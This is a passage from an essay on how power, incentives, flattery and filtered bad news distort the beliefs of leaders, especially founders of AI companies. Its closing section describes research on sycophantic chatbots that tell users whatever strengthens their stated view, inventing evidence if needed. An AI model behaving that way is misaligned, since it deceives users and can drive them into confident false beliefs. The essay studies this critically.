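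De Wit and colleagues then ran an experiment with 217 managers and other professionals in Chile and the Netherlands. Some described an occasion at work when power had felt like a responsibility, some described one when it had felt like an opportunity, and the rest described their last working day. All had already estimated three prices, such as the cost of a luxury holiday, and could now revise their estimates after seeing an expert's figures. The responsibility group took more advice than the opportunity group (p = .013). It also took more than the working-day group, though this difference was less certain (p = .088). The opportunity and working-day groups did not differ reliably, so De Wit and colleagues infer that managers normally think of their power as an opportunity.

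In a final experiment, 75 volunteers each served as "captain" of a two-person team. One group read a job description that presented the captain's powers as duties, a second group read one that presented the same powers as freedoms, and a third read only that the captain makes the final decisions. Captains who read about duties again took the most advice, a full standard deviation more than the third group. That is a very large effect, but with only about 24 people in each group, the true effect could be much smaller.

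In the final experiment by De Wit and colleagues, seeing power as a responsibility did not make captains less confident, but they thought the advice was more valuable. This fits Wang and Du's finding that people take less advice when they are confident in their own estimate and more when they trust the adviser's. A leader can therefore be very confident and still listen if she expects to learn something. Leaders of AI companies often speak publicly about their responsibilities, but they may not think of their power that way when they make decisions.

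The kind of power may matter too. In *A two-factor scale of perceived power*, Kim and May (2025) distinguish *social power*, the ability to control what others do, from *personal power*, the ability to resist other people's influence. They found that feeling personal power made people more likely to seek advice, while feeling social power made them less likely to. They suggest that people used to giving orders come to overrate their own knowledge. People who feel safe from pressure have no such reason to look down on other people's opinions.

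Someone who seeks advice may not follow it, and one item on the personal power scale is "I can ignore others when I make my decisions". A founder who holds most of a company's votes has a great deal of both kinds of power, because she can direct the staff, and the other shareholders cannot outvote her. Kim and May's results give reasons to expect that she will ask for advice more often than other people, and also reasons to expect the opposite.

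### Weak points in the evidence

One of the best-known experiments in the field has not held up well. In 2006 Adam Galinsky and colleagues asked people to write about having or lacking power and then to draw a capital E on their own foreheads. People can draw the E to face the right way for someone looking at them, or to face the right way from their own point of view, which makes it backwards for others. Those who had written about having power drew the backwards E more often. Galinsky and colleagues concluded that power makes people less likely to consider how things look to others.

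Many Labs 3, a 2016 project in which many research groups ran the same set of experiments, found no evidence of this effect. FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, an entry in a database of replications, lists that result as a failed replication. Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, repeated the study in person and with online samples in the United States and Britain. Only the American online sample leaned in the expected direction. The combined odds ratio was 0.85, where 1 would mean no difference, and the 95% confidence interval of 0.55 to 1.33 allows for a moderate effect in either direction.

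These failures remove a popular piece of evidence, but they don't show that powerful people understand others well. Drawing a letter so that someone else can read it requires a sense of what that person sees. Knowing that an employee is afraid to speak is a different skill, and a leader could have one without the other.

Research on generosity is also mixed. *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) pooled 106 effects from 48 papers with 14,871 participants and found no significant overall effect of a temporary feeling of power on helping, giving or cooperating. Sabey reports that powerful people help more, but Zhu and colleagues considered only temporary feelings of power, which may explain some of the disagreement.

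The overall average seems to combine opposite effects. Power increased generosity by 0.75 standard deviations when other people could see what participants did, but reduced it by 0.37 when nobody could see. The confidence interval for that reduction just includes zero. Power also increased generosity when the request appealed to the participant's own interests (by 0.72), but not when it appealed to the good of others. Each of these figures is based on only 6 to 13 effects. If the same is true of leaders, their public generosity is weak evidence of how they act in private.

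The null result calls for some caution because about a fifth of the effects in the published list of studies lie outside their own confidence intervals. One, for example, is −0.88 with an interval from 0.62 to 1.14. This looks like a clerical error, with the sign reversed on one number but not the others. If the intervals are right and the estimates are wrong, the true average effect of power on generosity is higher than the paper reports.

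More generally, most studies of power have no neutral group. *Low power individuals in social power research* (Schaerer, du Plessis and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 399 studies from 153 articles and found that 257 had only a high-power group and a low-power group. Comparing those two groups cannot show which one changed. See and colleagues' third study also had a neutral group, who wrote about their meals. Without them, the weights of 0.19 for high power and 0.28 for low power could equally have meant that power makes people ignore advice or that powerlessness makes them defer to it.

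Researchers often attribute a difference between high-power and low-power groups to one of them without a neutral group for comparison. Schaerer and colleagues found that researchers credited the result to high power in 52.5% of the high-versus-low studies whose discussions they could code, and to low power in only 6.2%. Only 68 of the 399 studies included high-power, low-power and neutral groups. In two experiments of their own, Schaerer and colleagues found that people with low power were less ready to act, as the usual theories predict, but treated others as objects to the same extent as people with high power did. A study that compared only those two groups would have found no difference in how they treated others and missed the effect.

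Leigh Tost, Francesca Gino and Richard Larrick (2012) also reported that powerful people discount advice, and suggested that feelings of competition are part of the reason. De Wit and colleagues, however, measured competitiveness in their final experiment and found that it did not explain why some captains listened more than others. Investigations into possible misconduct in Gino's other work have since made researchers more cautious about papers she co-wrote. Those investigations are not evidence against the 2012 paper, but relying on it without an independent check of its data would be unwise. The case that power affects advice taking can be based on See and colleagues' experiments instead.

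### Overconfidence among executives

Experiments show how a brief feeling of power can affect ordinary people. Researchers studying executives mostly have to look for signs of overconfidence in what the executives buy, sell and predict.

Much of a chief executive's wealth and career already depends on one company, so a cautious executive would usually cash in valuable stock options early and spread the money across other investments. In *Who Makes Acquisitions?* (2008), the economists Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate classed chief executives who kept such options for unusually long as overconfident. These executives were more likely to buy other companies, especially when they could pay without raising outside money, and investors reacted worse to their deals.

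This measure is ingenious because it relies on what executives do with their own money. An executive who publicly praises her company may only be trying to raise its share price, but one who also keeps her wealth in it probably believes what she says. But she might have other reasons to keep her options, such as a taste for risk or a wish to reassure investors. And if she is overconfident, she may have been that way long before she became chief executive.

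Itzhak Ben-David, John Graham and Campbell Harvey tested calibration more directly in *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013). They asked financial executives to forecast the return on the American stock market and to give a range that should contain the outcome 80% of the time. The outcome fell inside these ranges far less than 80% of the time. The executives were too sure of their forecasts even though none controlled the stock market.

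The number of forecasts makes this evidence look more precise than it is. If 300 executives forecast the same quarter, one surprise can make nearly all of them wrong, so their answers are much less informative than 300 separate predictions. A long series of quarters helps with this problem, but it can't show whether power made the executives worse, because people without any power also tend to give ranges that are too narrow. Testing this would require comparing the executives with similar people who have less power, such as their deputies.

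In *Explaining the Premiums Paid for Large Acquisitions* (1997), Mathew Hayward and Donald Hambrick found that chief executives tended to pay a larger premium over the market price when their companies had recently done well, when the press had recently praised them, and when they were paid much more than the next most senior executive. The pattern was stronger where the board was less able to supervise them. Hayward and Hambrick interpret this as hubris, or exaggerated self-confidence. Flattery from subordinates might have a similar effect to praise in the press.

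Some of this can be explained with less psychology. A company that has done well has more money to spend, and journalists like to write about ambitious executives, who may already have been planning large purchases. The board's role is harder to explain this way, but executives with weak boards may overpay for many reasons. Some may simply want to run a bigger company, and overpay even though they know what the target is worth.

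In 2009, David Owen, a doctor and former British foreign secretary, and the psychiatrist Jonathan Davidson proposed that some leaders develop a "hubris syndrome", a change of personality that begins after they gain power and usually fades after they lose it. Its signs include contempt for advice, excessive confidence in one's own judgement and a loss of contact with reality. Owen and Davidson based the idea on the lives of American presidents and British prime ministers over a century.

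The syndrome is not an established diagnosis, and several of its signs overlap with those of narcissistic personality disorder. Biographers also know how events turned out, so they may see a prime minister's firmness as a symptom if a war went badly and as courage if it was won. In a stronger test, people who did not know the outcome would judge leaders' letters and speeches from before and after they took office. The test would also need to include leaders who held power for just as long without anyone calling them arrogant.

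Owen and Davidson's claim is about change over time, which researchers cannot detect by comparing executives at a single moment. The overconfidence they find among executives could therefore be a selection effect, meaning that overconfident people are more likely to become executives. Success could also produce it, because a founder whose first product does well gains both power and confidence. Even in a before-and-after study, researchers could mistake the effect of that success for the effect of holding the post.

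## How incentives change sincere beliefs

People with no power over anyone can also end up believing what suits them. Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) is still the standard account of how this happens. People who want a particular conclusion also want to be reasonable, so they look for a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and they accept the conclusion only if they can build one. But what they want affects which memories, facts and rules come to mind. Because they don't notice this, they don't realize that they might have built an equally good case for the opposite conclusion.

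In an experiment by Klein and Kunda, participants saw a man get a perfect score in a history quiz. Those who expected to be his partner in a later game rated his ability more highly than those who expected to play against him. Compared with the future partners, the future opponents thought that luck mattered more in the quiz and expected the average student to score higher. But even they rated him above average, because they couldn't explain away a perfect score. Similarly, an executive may be able to explain away two failures when a new AI model takes ten safety tests, but she will probably have to accept that the model is unsafe if it fails all ten.

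### Where the wish gets in

People's wishes can affect what they look for in their own memories. Sanitioso, Kunda and Fong led some students to believe that introverts do better academically, and others to believe that extraverts do. The students then recalled more occasions when they had behaved in the favoured way, and recalled them faster. The effect was limited, since extraverts in every group still saw themselves as more extraverted than the introverts did.

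Incentives can also affect how hard people test a claim. Kunda had men and women read an article saying that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. Men showed no such difference, and neither did women when the article described the risk as mild. Prior knowledge about caffeine is therefore a less likely explanation, because men who consumed a lot of it presumably knew the same things.

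Incentives may also lead people to choose a different rule of reasoning. In one puzzle, a witness says that the car in a hit-and-run accident was green, and participants learn how common green cars are. They usually make the mistake of ignoring how common the cars are. When Ginossar and Trope asked participants to answer as the lawyer for the company with the green cars, the participants took this information into account. They may have been looking for a rule that helped their client, though Kunda notes that they may just have thought harder. Executives also have many rules to choose from. For example, "one incident is too small a sample" is a sound principle, but executives are likely to think of it sooner after an accident than after praise from a single customer.

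Strong prior beliefs could also explain much of this evidence. Someone with good reasons for a belief should be suspicious of evidence against it, whatever she wants to be true. An engineer who has seen 50 smooth launches can reasonably doubt a new test that predicts disaster for the next one. Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, points out that an honest reasoner with strong prior beliefs and a motivated one can reach the same conclusion from the same evidence, so telling them apart requires examining how they reached it. Yang gave AI agents identical data under different labels. Their conclusions shifted towards what they already believed, but the evidence that they had analysed the data selectively was only suggestive. With people, researchers can avoid much of the problem by assigning the incentive at random, since this doesn't change what anyone believed beforehand.

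### Giving people a stake at random

*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995) describes an experiment with a mock trial. Pairs of participants read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case, in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. One played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Before they negotiated, each privately guessed what the judge had awarded, with a bonus for a close guess. Some learned their role before reading the testimony, and the rest learned it afterwards.

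When participants knew their side from the start, the motorcyclists' guesses averaged about $18,500 higher than the drivers'. When they learned their side only after reading, the gap was about $7,000. Pairs who knew their sides from the start failed to settle 28% of the time, compared with 6% for the others, even though failing to settle cost both of them money. Everyone had a stake by the time they guessed, so most of the distortion must have arisen while they were reading. Kunda reports something similar about accuracy. Telling people that they will have to justify their judgement makes them more careful if they hear it before they see the evidence, but not if they hear it afterwards.

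More information can make people's beliefs more one-sided. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric interpretations of fairness*, ran simulated negotiations in which failure to agree led to a costly strike. Strikes lasted longer when the two sides' ideas of a fair deal were more self-serving, and giving the negotiators more background on the dispute made those ideas more one-sided. Similarly, a longer report gives an executive more facts from which to choose the ones that suit them.

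The people in these studies were arguing for themselves, whereas auditors are supposed to be neutral. *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested whether that role protects them from bias. Participants valued a fictional company as its buyer, its seller or an auditor working for one of them. Auditors working for the seller valued the company more highly than those working for the buyer. The gap was about 30%, according to a 2002 article on this research that Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore wrote for managers. It persisted when the auditors gave private estimates and could earn money by matching those of impartial experts, so they seem to have believed their own figures. An outside evaluator hired by an AI company could therefore be too lenient without trying to please the company.

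Founders spend much of their time persuading investors, recruits and customers, and this could affect their beliefs. *Deception and Self-Deception* (Schwardmann and van der Weele, 2019) reports two experiments in which a total of 688 people did a difficult mental task. The researchers then told half of them that they could earn money by convincing others, face to face, that they had done well. Even before these conversations began, that half had become more overconfident in their private estimates of how they had done. The researchers also raised some people's confidence at random, by giving them feedback that depended partly on luck, and those people were more persuasive.

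People may make a sales pitch for strategic reasons and then come to believe its distortions, which makes the pitch more persuasive. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) found something similar at debating competitions, where organisers assign sides at random. Debaters came to think the facts favoured the side they had to argue. The effect was smaller than in laboratory studies, but it persisted after an hour of hearing the other side's arguments.

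### The price of a pleasant belief

*Optimal Expectations* (Brunnermeier and Parker, 2005) proposes that people end up with beliefs that lead to worse decisions because they enjoy looking forward to good outcomes. Someone who expects her company to succeed is happier today, whatever happens later. But if her expectation is too high, she will make mistakes when she acts on it. The paper assumes that people unconsciously adopt the beliefs that make them happiest on average over their lives, counting both effects. There are limits to what they can believe. A person may convince herself that her lottery ticket will win, but not that she'll win without a ticket.

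A simplified version, meant only as an illustration, makes the trade-off easier to see. Let p be the true probability that a project succeeds and q the probability that its founder believes. Each unit of belief gives her a benefit b, in comfort or motivation, and an error costs her k(q − p)²/2, so that large errors cost much more than small ones. Her net benefit is

bq − k(q − p)²/2

which is greatest when b = k(q − p), or

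q = p + b/k

With p = 0.6, b = 0.1 and k = 0.5, she believes that the chance of success is 0.8. The extra 0.2 gives her a benefit of 0.02 and a loss of 0.01. With a smaller error, the loss is smaller relative to the benefit. Moving from 0.6 to 0.62 gives her a benefit of 0.002 and a loss of 0.0001, a twentieth as much. This is why Brunnermeier and Parker expect nearly everyone to be a little too optimistic.

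Now suppose that she bears only half the loss from her errors and other people bear the rest. Her own k falls to 0.25 and q rises to 1, so she is certain of success when the true chance is 60%. The total loss from her error rises from 0.01 to 0.04, and half of it falls on people who get none of the comfort. A leader who cares about those people will feel some of their losses as her own. This reduces the added distortion, but she would have to count their losses fully to remove it.

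The formula assumes that the harm from a distorted belief changes smoothly, but many real decisions are yes or no. In the earlier launch example, launching made sense only if the chance of a serious fault was below 10%. If the true chance is 25%, a leader can believe 15% without harm, because she still holds back. If she lets herself believe 9%, she launches and bears the full consequences of the mistake. Beliefs can therefore drift with little harm as long as no decision depends on them. A chief executive who would do the same things this year whether the risk of catastrophe was 2% or 20% has little to lose by settling on 2%. This becomes a problem when a later decision does depend on that number and she has believed it for years.

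*Mindful Economics* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2016) argues that people value beliefs as much for being useful as for being comforting. Confidence can keep people working on a long project they would otherwise abandon and help them convince others. The paper describes several ways people protect a valued belief. They may avoid finding out the truth, as many of those at risk of Huntington's disease do when they refuse a free and accurate test. They may receive bad news but fail to take it in. They may also do things that seem to prove what they hope is true, like a sick person who does something strenuous to show that nothing is wrong.

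Knowing that one tends to forget bad news only partly corrects for it. Suppose half of the news about a project is bad, and its founder forgets half of the bad news. She will remember bad news only 25% of the time. If she doesn't know that she forgets, she will think all is well the other 75% of the time, though it is well only 50% of the time. If she does know, then whenever she remembers no bad news she will be 67% confident that the project is going well, because it is going well in 50 of every 75 such cases. That confidence is correct on average, but it is too high when she has forgotten a real warning and too low when the project is going well.

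People seem to forget bad feedback about themselves more readily than good feedback. In *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs* (2020), Florian Zimmermann had participants take an intelligence test and estimate the chance that they ranked in the top half of a group of ten. He then told them how they compared with three randomly chosen members of the group. Both good and bad feedback changed their estimates immediately afterwards. A month later, good feedback still had an effect, but the effect of bad feedback had largely faded. Participants were also worse at recalling bad feedback. A large reward for correct recall narrowed that difference, so at least some of them still had the memory but had not been using it.

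### Does paying for accuracy help?

If people weigh the comfort of a belief against the harm of being wrong, they should be more accurate when being wrong would hurt them more. *Beliefs and Misbeliefs* (Bénabou, 2021) describes motivated beliefs as resistant to evidence but responsive to what people stand to gain or lose. Zimmermann's finding on rewards for recall fits this, but other results don't.

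Guy Mayraz's *Wishful Thinking* (2011) describes an experiment in which participants looked at price charts and predicted the next price. "Farmers" gained if the price was high and "bakers" gained if it was low, and both also earned money for accurate predictions. The farmers predicted higher prices than the bakers. Raising the payment for accuracy did not shrink the gap, although the simple formula above implies it should. In the debating study, multiplying the reward for accuracy by ten did not reduce the bias either.

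Kunda suggested in 1990 that wanting to be accurate might even increase bias in people who also want a particular answer, because they would work harder to justify it. She knew of no serious test of the idea. This possibility is worrying for leaders, who usually care a great deal about both being right and reaching one particular answer.

Payment can also change what people report without changing what they believe. Republicans and Democrats in the United States give different answers to factual questions about the economy. *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (Bullock, Gerber and colleagues, 2015) found that small payments for correct answers, and for admitting ignorance, sharply reduced the difference. Many respondents had apparently answered to support their party, rather than because motivated reasoning had changed their beliefs. Similarly, if a leader's forecasts become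 more sober when money depends on them, her earlier forecasts may have exaggerated what she believed.

Other studies cast doubt on wishful thinking itself. In the simplest experiments, people more often predict that they will draw a marked card when drawing it would win them money. *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (Krizan and Windschitl, 2007) reviewed the research and found that this result was robust, but found little good evidence of the effect outside card drawing. Such a prediction may be closer to a guess made for fun than to a belief. Kunda cites an experiment in which people who had worked hard to prepare for a test thought they were more likely to have to take it than other participants did, although both groups gave the same percentages for people in their position. The two groups may have agreed on the number and disagreed about whether it was high.

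The evidence on good and bad news is also mixed. Bénabou and Tirole cite experiments by Eil and Rao and by Möbius and colleagues, in which people adjusted their opinion of their own intelligence properly after good news but too little after bad news. In *Good News and Bad News Are Still News* (2019), Alexander Coutts compared news about people's abilities, news about their money and news that didn't matter to them. He found uneven updating in all three cases, and wishful thinking cannot explain it in the third.

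Studies that asked people to interpret a body of evidence, such as testimony or a company's accounts, give more consistent results than studies that asked them to update a stated probability. Kunda's theory would predict this, since testimony gives people more material to build a case from than a percentage does. Most of a technology leader's important decisions depend on evidence that has to be interpreted.

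### Do small biases compound?

Each of these effects is modest, but Seth Herd, who studied the brain mechanisms of bias before he moved to AI alignment, argues that together they have a much larger effect. When people think about a complicated question, they choose how to frame it, select and judge evidence, and remember some of it. They also rely on other people who have been through the same steps. If each step favours the same answer, the biases multiply. Herd thinks this is especially serious for questions about AI risk, where there is hardly any feedback to correct mistakes.

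He roughly estimates the size of this effect and stresses that many of his numbers are guesses. He expresses each bias as a factor that multiplies the odds a person gives to her favoured answer. For someone who takes care to read both sides, he uses eight factors between 1.1 and 1.25. Their product is 2.86, which he reduces to 2.30 because the biases won't all point the same way. If the evidence is evenly balanced, this person will be about 70% confident when she should be 50% confident. For a typical participant in psychology experiments, his combined factor is 6.6, which gives about 87% confidence on the same evidence.

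These totals are fragile. Four of the eight factors represent other people's influence, and Herd mostly assumes that they are the same size as the individual ones. Without those four, the careful reader's total is 1.69 before any adjustment, and her confidence is 63%. Some of the other figures come from studies in which people rated the quality of arguments, and someone who rates an argument 12% higher hasn't necessarily changed her odds by 12%. The steps also overlap. A founder who has read only favourable reports has no unfavourable ones to forget, so multiplying the two biases counts some of the same distortion twice.

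His point about feedback holds up better because it doesn't depend on the exact total. Suppose the evidence is 100 to 1 against a founder's belief. A bias that shifts the odds by a factor of 2.3 reduces that to about 43 to 1, so she still gives her belief only about a 2% chance. With balanced evidence, the same bias raises her confidence from 50% to about 70%. Sales figures can eventually be one-sided enough to correct a founder who overrates her product, but there is much less evidence about the largest AI risks.

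The argument applies equally to people who expect disaster, as Herd himself says, because their reputations and friendships also depend on their views. It is therefore a reason for nearly everyone in the field to be less confident, but it doesn't show which side is wrong.

### What a founder stands to lose

The experiments isolate one incentive at a time. The founder of an AI company has several, and they don't all favour the same beliefs.

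Equity gives her a reason to believe that the company will do well. It also makes commercial mistakes expensive for her, because her shares will fall if she overestimates demand. In the formula, both b and k are large. But when a mistake harms outsiders, she can't lose more than her shares are worth. Suppose she owns $2 billion of stock. A launch has a 95% chance of raising its value by 10% and a 5% chance of causing an accident that wipes out the company and does $500 billion of damage to other people. Her own expected gain is $90 million (0.95 × $200 million − 0.05 × $2 billion), while the expected loss to everyone else is $25 billion. If she cared only about her money, she would launch even if she judged the risk accurately. Most people would find it hard to think of themselves in that way, so she may protect her self-respect by concluding that the chance of an accident is tiny.

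A founder's status depends on what other people think of her now, so a belief can raise it long before anyone knows whether the belief is true. Schwardmann and van der Weele's results suggest that a founder who has to impress investors every week will become more confident than her evidence justifies. But which beliefs raise her status depends on her audience. If the researchers she most wants to hire admire caution, she gains status by taking risks seriously.

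If a founder started her company to make AI safer, that mission would still influence her if she gave away all her shares. She has a strong reason to believe that the company makes a real difference and that the world would be worse off if it stopped. Nobody can measure that difference, so she can easily build a reasonable case for it. The mission also makes doubt more painful than the risk of losing money would, because if she is wrong, she may have spent years adding to the danger she meant to reduce.

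A person's identity is her picture of the kind of person she is, and even a trivial identity can affect her judgement. Herd describes a 2026 experiment by Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski, who gave people a personality test and then told them, falsely and at random, that they resembled the people of a particular country. This slightly changed which claims they believed. A founder who thinks of herself as careful is far more attached to that identity. She might treat the size of her safety team as proof that she is careful, much as a sick person treats strenuous activity as proof of health, and then ask fewer questions about what the team has found. Bénabou and Tirole regard anger as a sign of a protected belief, because someone who only wanted the truth would welcome more evidence. Anger is a useful but unreliable clue, since people also get angry when someone accuses them unfairly.

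Finding out which of these incentives matters most would require changing one and leaving the others alone. If a founder sold her shares and her forecasts didn't change, money was probably not the main influence on them. But founders' incentives rarely change one at a time. A founder who resigns usually gives up her status and her part in the mission on the same day, and often keeps her shares.

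## How bad news is lost before it reaches the top

Most of the evidence that reaches leaders comes through people with incentives of their own. A project manager usually knows better than the chief executive whether a product will be ready on time. But if his bonus depends on the project and an honest answer could end it, he has a reason to wait a month and hope the problem goes away. He can also play the problem down without lying, by talking mostly about what went well or calling a serious fault a "known issue".

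### Paying people to agree

A sensible employer can turn staff into flatterers without wanting to. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) explains how, using a model that many later writers have used. In the model, the problem starts when a firm has to judge its workers' performance subjectively.

Suppose a boss needs to know how many weeks a safeguard will take to build. An engineer can investigate, and the harder he works, the more accurate his estimate will be. The boss has a rougher estimate of her own. Nobody will learn the true figure in time to base his pay on it, so she can only reward him for coming close to her estimate. This encourages some effort, because her estimate is roughly right and a more accurate one is likely to be closer to it. But if he can find out her estimate, he can get even closer by repeating it instead of reporting his own.

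A simplified version with invented numbers shows how much is lost. Suppose the engineer's own estimate is 20 weeks, and his estimates are typically off by 3 weeks. The boss's are typically off by 6. From her remarks in meetings he gathers that she expects about 10 weeks, and his impression of her view is typically off by 2. He reports a weighted average of his own estimate and his impression of hers:

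report = w × (his estimate) + (1 − w) × (his impression of hers)

If the errors are independent, he gets as close as possible to her estimate by choosing

w = h²/(h² + s² + b²)

where h is the typical error in his impression, s is the typical error in his own estimate and b is the typical error in hers. Here w is 4/(4 + 9 + 36), or 0.08, so he reports 10.8 weeks. If he had only a vague impression of her view, typically off by 10 weeks, he would report 16.9. If he had no idea what she thought, he would report 20.

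The boss can't easily work backwards from the engineer's report of 10.8 weeks to his own estimate of 20, even if she knows exactly what he is doing. His own estimate makes up so little of the report that any mistake she makes about what he has heard grows elevenfold in the calculation, so a two-week mistake would put her more than 22 weeks out. The engineer also now has little reason to research the question himself. Doing so brings his report only slightly closer to her estimate (a typical gap of 1.9 weeks instead of 2), while listening carefully in meetings helps him a great deal.

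Prendergast concludes that a firm may do better to give up this kind of incentive pay, accepting less effort in return for more honesty. The model also predicts that bosses will make more decisions themselves, because they learn less from the people below them.

Other economists dispute how general the problem is. Ewerhart and Schmitz, in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, show that a well-designed contract can get the worker both to make an effort and to report truthfully. But a subordinate who wants a promotion is usually responding to his boss's general opinion of him, which no contract spells out.

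*Why Yes Men*, a post on the economist Robin Hanson's blog, makes a different objection. In Prendergast's model, a boss should hide her opinion for as long as possible, because once she reveals it she can no longer reward independent work. But real bosses with yes-men tend to make their opinions clear. The post suggests that this is because their own bosses judge them partly by whether their subordinates agree with them. Even a chief executive has to impress investors and customers, and a united team looks competent. The post has no data, and one reader replies that where he has worked, technical staff preferred to show they were cleverer than management. AI researchers may well be like this, at least on technical questions.

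The model applies only where the truth comes out too late to affect pay. A sales manager's forecast can be checked against actual sales within months, so his boss can reward accuracy. But an estimate of whether people could lose control of a future AI system may never be checked against an outcome. Leaders should therefore expect the most conformity on the questions where they have the fewest other ways to find out that they are wrong.

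### What goes missing between ranks

Bad news can also get lost when people aren't trying to please their superiors. In *Organizations* (1958), James March and Herbert Simon described *uncertainty absorption*, in which people draw a conclusion from evidence and pass on only the conclusion. The recipient can't judge how sound it is and can only decide how much to trust the sender.

Suppose a tester tries 50 times to get past a safeguard and succeeds four times. She writes that she tested only in English and ran out of time. Her team leader reports that the safeguard blocks 92% of attempts. The head of the department tells the executives that it works well, and they tell the chief executive that it is ready. Each report fairly summarizes the one before. But with only 50 attempts, the true failure rate could easily be anywhere from 2% to 19%, and nobody knows how well the safeguard works in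 other languages. The chief executive can't learn either fact from the word "ready".

Managers have to summarise, because no chief executive could read every tester's notes. But doubts take more words than conclusions and are the easiest thing to cut. The GPT-4o testers' doubts reached the decision-makers, but before the space shuttle Challenger's fatal launch in 1986, engineers' doubts about the cold never reached the most senior officials.

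The more ranks bad news passes through, the less of it reaches the top. If there are five ranks and each passes on 80% of the bad news it hears, only 33% (0.8⁵) reaches the top, even though no single manager has done anything remarkable. For 80% to arrive, each rank would have to pass on nearly 96%. Good news probably travels more easily. If each rank passes on 95% of it, 77% arrives. If the company produces equal amounts of good and bad news, only 30% of what its leader hears will then be bad.

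A leader who knows that bad news is filtered can estimate how many of her projects have faults she hasn't heard about, but she can't tell which ones. Suppose 30% of projects have a serious fault, and word of a fault reaches her a third of the time. If she has heard nothing bad about a project, there is still a 22% chance that it has a serious fault.

The 80% figure is invented, and real managers don't treat all bad news alike. They may report a fire within minutes but keep a slowly growing doubt to themselves for a year. Boards have the same difficulty, since they hear about the company mainly from the chief executive. When OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in 2023, they gave his lack of candour as the reason.

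### Flattery and fear in real companies

In *Set Up for a Fall* (2011), Sun Hyun Park, James Westphal and Ithai Stern studied how flattery affects the person who receives it. They surveyed several hundred chief executives of large and mid-sized American companies, along with other senior managers and directors. These colleagues are useful to survey because they know better than the chief executive when their praise is insincere. The study covered compliments and *opinion conformity*, which means that people voice agreement with someone whatever they privately think.

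Chief executives who received more flattery and agreement rated their own strategic judgement and leadership more highly. They were then less likely to change strategy when their companies did badly, and the poor results tended to continue. They were also more likely to lose their jobs.

This was a survey, not an experiment, so the cause could run the other way. Conceited chief executives may attract flattery or hire people who are good at it. Sticking to a strategy through bad results is also sometimes right, although that is a less likely explanation here because performance stayed poor. Still, the findings fit those of See and colleagues on power and advice. In both cases, more confident people responded less to signs that they were wrong.

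A leader can end up surrounded by people who agree with her even if nobody changes what they say. *Before LLM Psychosis, There Was Yes-Man Psychosis*, an essay from an online forum, argues that leaders tend to keep the people who agree with them and let the others go. Suppose a chief executive starts with five candid advisers and five agreeable ones. Each year she loses a fifth of the candid ones, and half of their replacements are candid. She will have about three candid advisers after five years and fewer than two after ten. This can happen without her noticing. One reader of the essay suggests that a leader seldom thinks "I hate this criticism" and is more likely to find the critic annoying or lacking in social skills.

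Fear can do more damage than flattery. In *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process*, Timo Vuori and Quy Huy (2016) studied why Nokia, which once dominated the mobile phone market, lost to Apple and Google in smartphones. They interviewed 76 people, including top managers, middle managers, engineers and outside experts, about the years 2005 to 2010.

Nokia's top managers were afraid of competitors and of missing targets. They pressed their staff for faster results without revealing how serious they thought the threat was, which left middle managers with a less accurate picture of the company's position. Middle managers were more afraid of their bosses, some of whom had a reputation for losing their tempers, and of losing status to colleagues who promised more. They therefore kept quiet about problems or gave optimistic reports. As a result, top managers believed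 that Nokia's software was in better shape than it was, and they put resources into new phones for the next quarter when the company needed a better operating system.

Everyone in the study knew that Nokia had failed, and former middle managers have an obvious reason to remember their bosses as frightening. The interviews also can't show that Nokia would have survived with kinder bosses. Steve Jobs frightened plenty of his staff at Apple, and Apple won. But Jobs was famous for examining products himself in great detail, so he may have relied less on what people dared to tell him.

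### Contracts that punish criticism

Exit agreements can discourage departing employees from speaking frankly, even though they should find it easiest because their boss can no longer hold back a promotion. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and to keep the promise secret. Anyone who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign, although he believed the shares at stake made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

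Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares, that he hadn't known about the threat to do so, and that he was embarrassed. Vox then published company documents that gave OpenAI this power and carried his signature. The signature shows that he could have known about the terms, but busy executives may sign many documents they haven't read. If his account is right, the head of the company didn't know about a policy that kept criticism from the public.

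OpenAI dropped the terms within days and released former employees from them, except where the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. Anthropic acknowledged in July 2024 that some of its severance agreements had included similar terms, and said people who had signed them were free to raise safety concerns.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, bars developers of frontier AI from using contracts or retaliation to silence employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The largest developers must also give staff an anonymous way to report such dangers, and must share those reports with officers and directors at least every quarter. This lets a warning reach the top without passing through the managers in between.

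The law mainly protects employees whose job involves assessing or managing the most serious safety risks, and a tester's feeling that a model is slightly off would not count as a specific danger. The law also doesn't remove the ordinary incentive to keep quiet. An employee who owns a lot of shares loses money when she publicises a fault, even if her contract allows it.

### Chatbots that agree with their users

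Some leaders now ask an AI model questions they might once have asked a colleague. Chatbots can be sycophantic for much the same reason as employees, since developers train them partly on users' approval, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) examines whether this sycophancy could lead even someone who reasons perfectly into "delusional spiraling", meaning growing confidence in a false belief over a long conversation.

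The simulated user wants to know whether a claim is true and starts out 50% confident that it is. In each round, she says that the claim is true or that it is false, with probabilities that match her current belief. The chatbot then looks at two pieces of evidence, each of which has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth and otherwise points the other way. An impartial chatbot reports one of them at random. A sycophantic chatbot reports whatever would most strengthen the opinion she just gave, inventing evidence if necessary. She then updates her belief by the rules of probability, assuming that the chatbot is impartial.

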